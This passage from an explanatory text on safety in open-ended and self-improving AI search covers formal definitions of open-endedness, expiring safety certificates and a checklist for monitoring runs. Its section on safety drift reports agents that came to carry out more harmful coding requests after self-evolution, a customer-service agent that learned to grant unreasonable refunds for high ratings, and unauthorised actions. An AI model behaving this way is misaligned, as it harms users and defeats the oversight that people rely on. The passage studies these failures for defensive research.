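One objection is that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nothing could ever count as safe enough. They answer this by adding independent arguments. If a statistical model and a sandbox each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Much of this benefit is lost if both overlook the same hazard, such as motor heat.

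The previous section showed that making $\delta$ very small requires few extra trials. But once $\delta$ is far below the chance that the model is wrong, reducing it further achieves almost nothing, and a second safeguard with different assumptions is a better use of effort.

### Why novelty makes this worse

An ordinary optimiser eventually settles in one region, so its model only has to be right on the path to that region. An open-ended search keeps entering new regions where nobody has tested the assumptions. If the assumptions have an independent 1% chance of failing for each new kind of candidate, the chance of at least one failure is about 39% after 50 kinds.

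A formal definition of open-endedness makes this loss of predictability explicit. Sheth and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, take it from work by Hughes and colleagues in 2024. An observer watches a system produce one artifact after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let $\mathrm{err}(t,n)$ be the expected error when an observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts predicts artifact number $n$. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

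- Novelty: for any $t<n$ there is a later artifact $m>n$ with $\mathrm{err}(t,m)>\mathrm{err}(t,n)$. An observer who stops learning after $t$ artifacts will always meet later ones that are harder to predict.
- Learnability: whenever $t<u<n$, $\mathrm{err}(u,n)<\mathrm{err}(t,n)$. An observer who has seen more of the history predicts later artifacts better.

A search that invents new gaits could be open-ended. Someone who stopped watching in week 10 might predict the gaits of week 50 badly, but someone who watched until week 40 would do better. Television static is unpredictable but not open-ended, because watching more of it does not help anyone predict what comes next.

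### Certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues use the same notation to describe how a safety certificate expires. Let $\mathrm{risk}(t,n)$ be the harm that an observer who has seen $t$ artifacts expects from artifact $n$. They call the artifact acceptably safe if this is at most $\epsilon$. Certification fails if, for some $t<n<m$,

$$\mathrm{risk}(t,n)\le\epsilon<\mathrm{risk}(t,m).$$

Both estimates in this formula use the knowledge available after $t$ artifacts, so the observer can already tell that the later artifact is too risky. The user is in more danger when the estimate for the later artifact is low but wrong, which the formula does not cover.

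Unpredictable behavior can also be harmless. A robot with motors too weak to break anything could keep surprising its observers. A certificate based on such a limit remains valid while the limit holds, but one based on similarity to past candidates expires as the search moves away from them. Users should therefore state the range that a certificate covers, such as a maximum speed, a type of terrain or a list of software tools, and renew it before trying anything outside that range. Renewal is possible because the search is learnable, meaning that newer data improve the predictions, but the new data have to come from safe trials.

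### Can a search have safety, speed and novelty?

According to Sheth and colleagues, improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily worsens the third. They argue for this but do not derive it from their definition. Their example is OpenClaw, whose community registry reportedly grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This example does not show that speed caused the vulnerabilities, because it includes no comparable project that grew more slowly.

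A search doesn't always have to give up speed or reach to stay safe. Adding a second starting point known to be safe can open up a new region without slowing the search or adding risk. GoOSE found good candidates faster than SafeOpt with a similar safety guarantee. Inside a sandbox that contains every effect, a search can explore quickly and widely without endangering anything outside.

A weaker version does hold. If knowledge and equipment stay the same and the failure budget is zero, each safe trial establishes safety only for candidates within a limited distance, so larger steps towards novelty need more preparatory trials. If the reachable safe set is also finite, the search eventually runs out of new candidates, however slowly it proceeds. It then needs new knowledge, such as another seed, to find more.

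Sheth and colleagues also answer three opposing views:

- Some researchers expect cooperative behaviour to emerge by itself in systems of many agents. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in open-ended ones. For irreparable harm there is a further problem, since the first catastrophe could happen before any cooperation emerges.
- Others value open-ended methods as a way to find weaknesses in AI models. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.
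- Sceptics argue that constraints will either fail or remove what makes open-ended search useful. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions. The sceptics are partly right, because a safe search may never reach some of the best candidates, but methods such as SafeOpt show that constraints can work when their assumptions hold.

### Staying close and limiting complexity

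Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration within a distance $\epsilon$ of behaviour known to be safe, but a fixed distance is not enough on its own. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the search on the dial could go from 0 to 3 in safe steps, but the next step would take it to 3.5, where the score is about −0.05. The permitted distance has to shrink with the margin, as it does under the Lipschitz rule. Sheth and colleagues also suggest Gaussian process confidence bounds, which take the margin into account.

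They also propose budgets that limit how complex artifacts become or how much each one differs from its parent. These budgets help keep human review manageable. But 100 small changes can add up to a large one, and simple candidates can be dangerous too, so the search still needs a separate safety test.

### Safety drift in self-evolving agents

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how the safety of AI agents changed as the agents improved themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned in its memory. In another, a search algorithm called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for the best workflow, meaning the sequence of steps an agent uses to write code. The researchers tested both agents on requests for harmful code before and after these changes, and again after adding a short instruction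 meant to restore safety:

| Agent and measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Two models that trained themselves on their own coding tasks became gradually less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

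Shao and colleagues also found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases, averaged over eight language models. That experiment had no earlier measurement for comparison, so it shows a weakness but doesn't show that the agents became less safe over time.

The AFlow experiment is the most relevant to search because AFlow selected workflows only by how well they solved coding problems. Its final workflow made three independent attempts and chose among them, and Shao and colleagues observed that it tended to choose more detailed answers. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, the refusal rate falls to $0.363^3$, or 4.8%. This is close to the measured 5.6%, so the selection step alone could explain most of the decline.

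But this was a single search with one language model, and none of its trials did irreparable harm. It shows that a search can produce less safe agents when its score ignores safety, but it doesn't show how often such a search would cause a catastrophe while it runs. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* and describe further studies, including EAL-Bench, which links unauthorised actions to false memories of having permission. They caution that similar failures in several descendants do not prove that one agent passed the flaw to the others, because the failures may have a common cause. They recommend building safety checks into the selection of candidates and tracking changes over whole lineages.

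A user should compare each new agent with the original seed as well as with its parent. If the refusal rate on harmful requests falls by half a percentage point each generation, no single comparison with a parent looks alarming, but after 100 generations the rate has dropped by 50 points.

### A checklist for judging a run

These checks apply to a physical or software search with numeric safety scores. The user should set them up before the first trial.

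1. Log near misses. Choose a warning level above the safety threshold and record every trial that falls below it. Before each trial, also record the model's predicted probability of such a near miss, and compare the sum of these probabilities with the actual count. If the model predicted two near misses and the log contains nine, the chance of a result that bad under a correct model is only about 1 in 4,000. This follows Ord and colleagues' advice to test a model of rare disasters on smaller, more common events. A log without near misses is weak evidence if the search hardly moved away from its seeds.

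2. Check the predicted margins. Save each prediction before its trial and count how many measured scores fall outside the interval, after widening it to allow for noise. With a width of 2 standard deviations, about one in 20 should do so. Four or more in 20 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Do the same count for the most novel candidates alone, because good predictions for familiar ones can hide bad predictions for the rest.

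3. Repeat the run from different seeds. Do this in a simulator first, since every real run adds risk, and report the worst result along with the average. Then go through the log of the real run with the Lipschitz or norm bound doubled. If many trials would no longer have passed the safety test, the safety of the run depended heavily on that constant.

4. Plant harmless stand-in hazards. Mark some safe regions as forbidden without telling the search where they are, and give it the same kind of warning signals that a real hazard would. For a robot, this could be a line on the floor with a sensor that reports the distance to it. For a coding agent, it could be a worthless file in a sandbox that triggers an alarm when the agent deletes it. If the search avoids 60 independent planted hazards that it would otherwise have run into, the user can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5%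 of hazards of that kind. The result does not cover other kinds of hazard.

5. Write a stopping rule. The run should stop if a score falls below the safety threshold, if two trials contradict the Lipschitz bound, if the predictions fail the test in step 2, or if an operator sees harm that no score measures. It should also stop before a candidate leaves the range that the safety certificate covers. Noise can push the measured score of a safe candidate below the threshold, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the allowance for measurement error in LoSBO to prevent such false alarms. Someone who does not depend on the results of the search should decide whether to restart it. A restart needs a corrected model and its own share of the total accepted risk.
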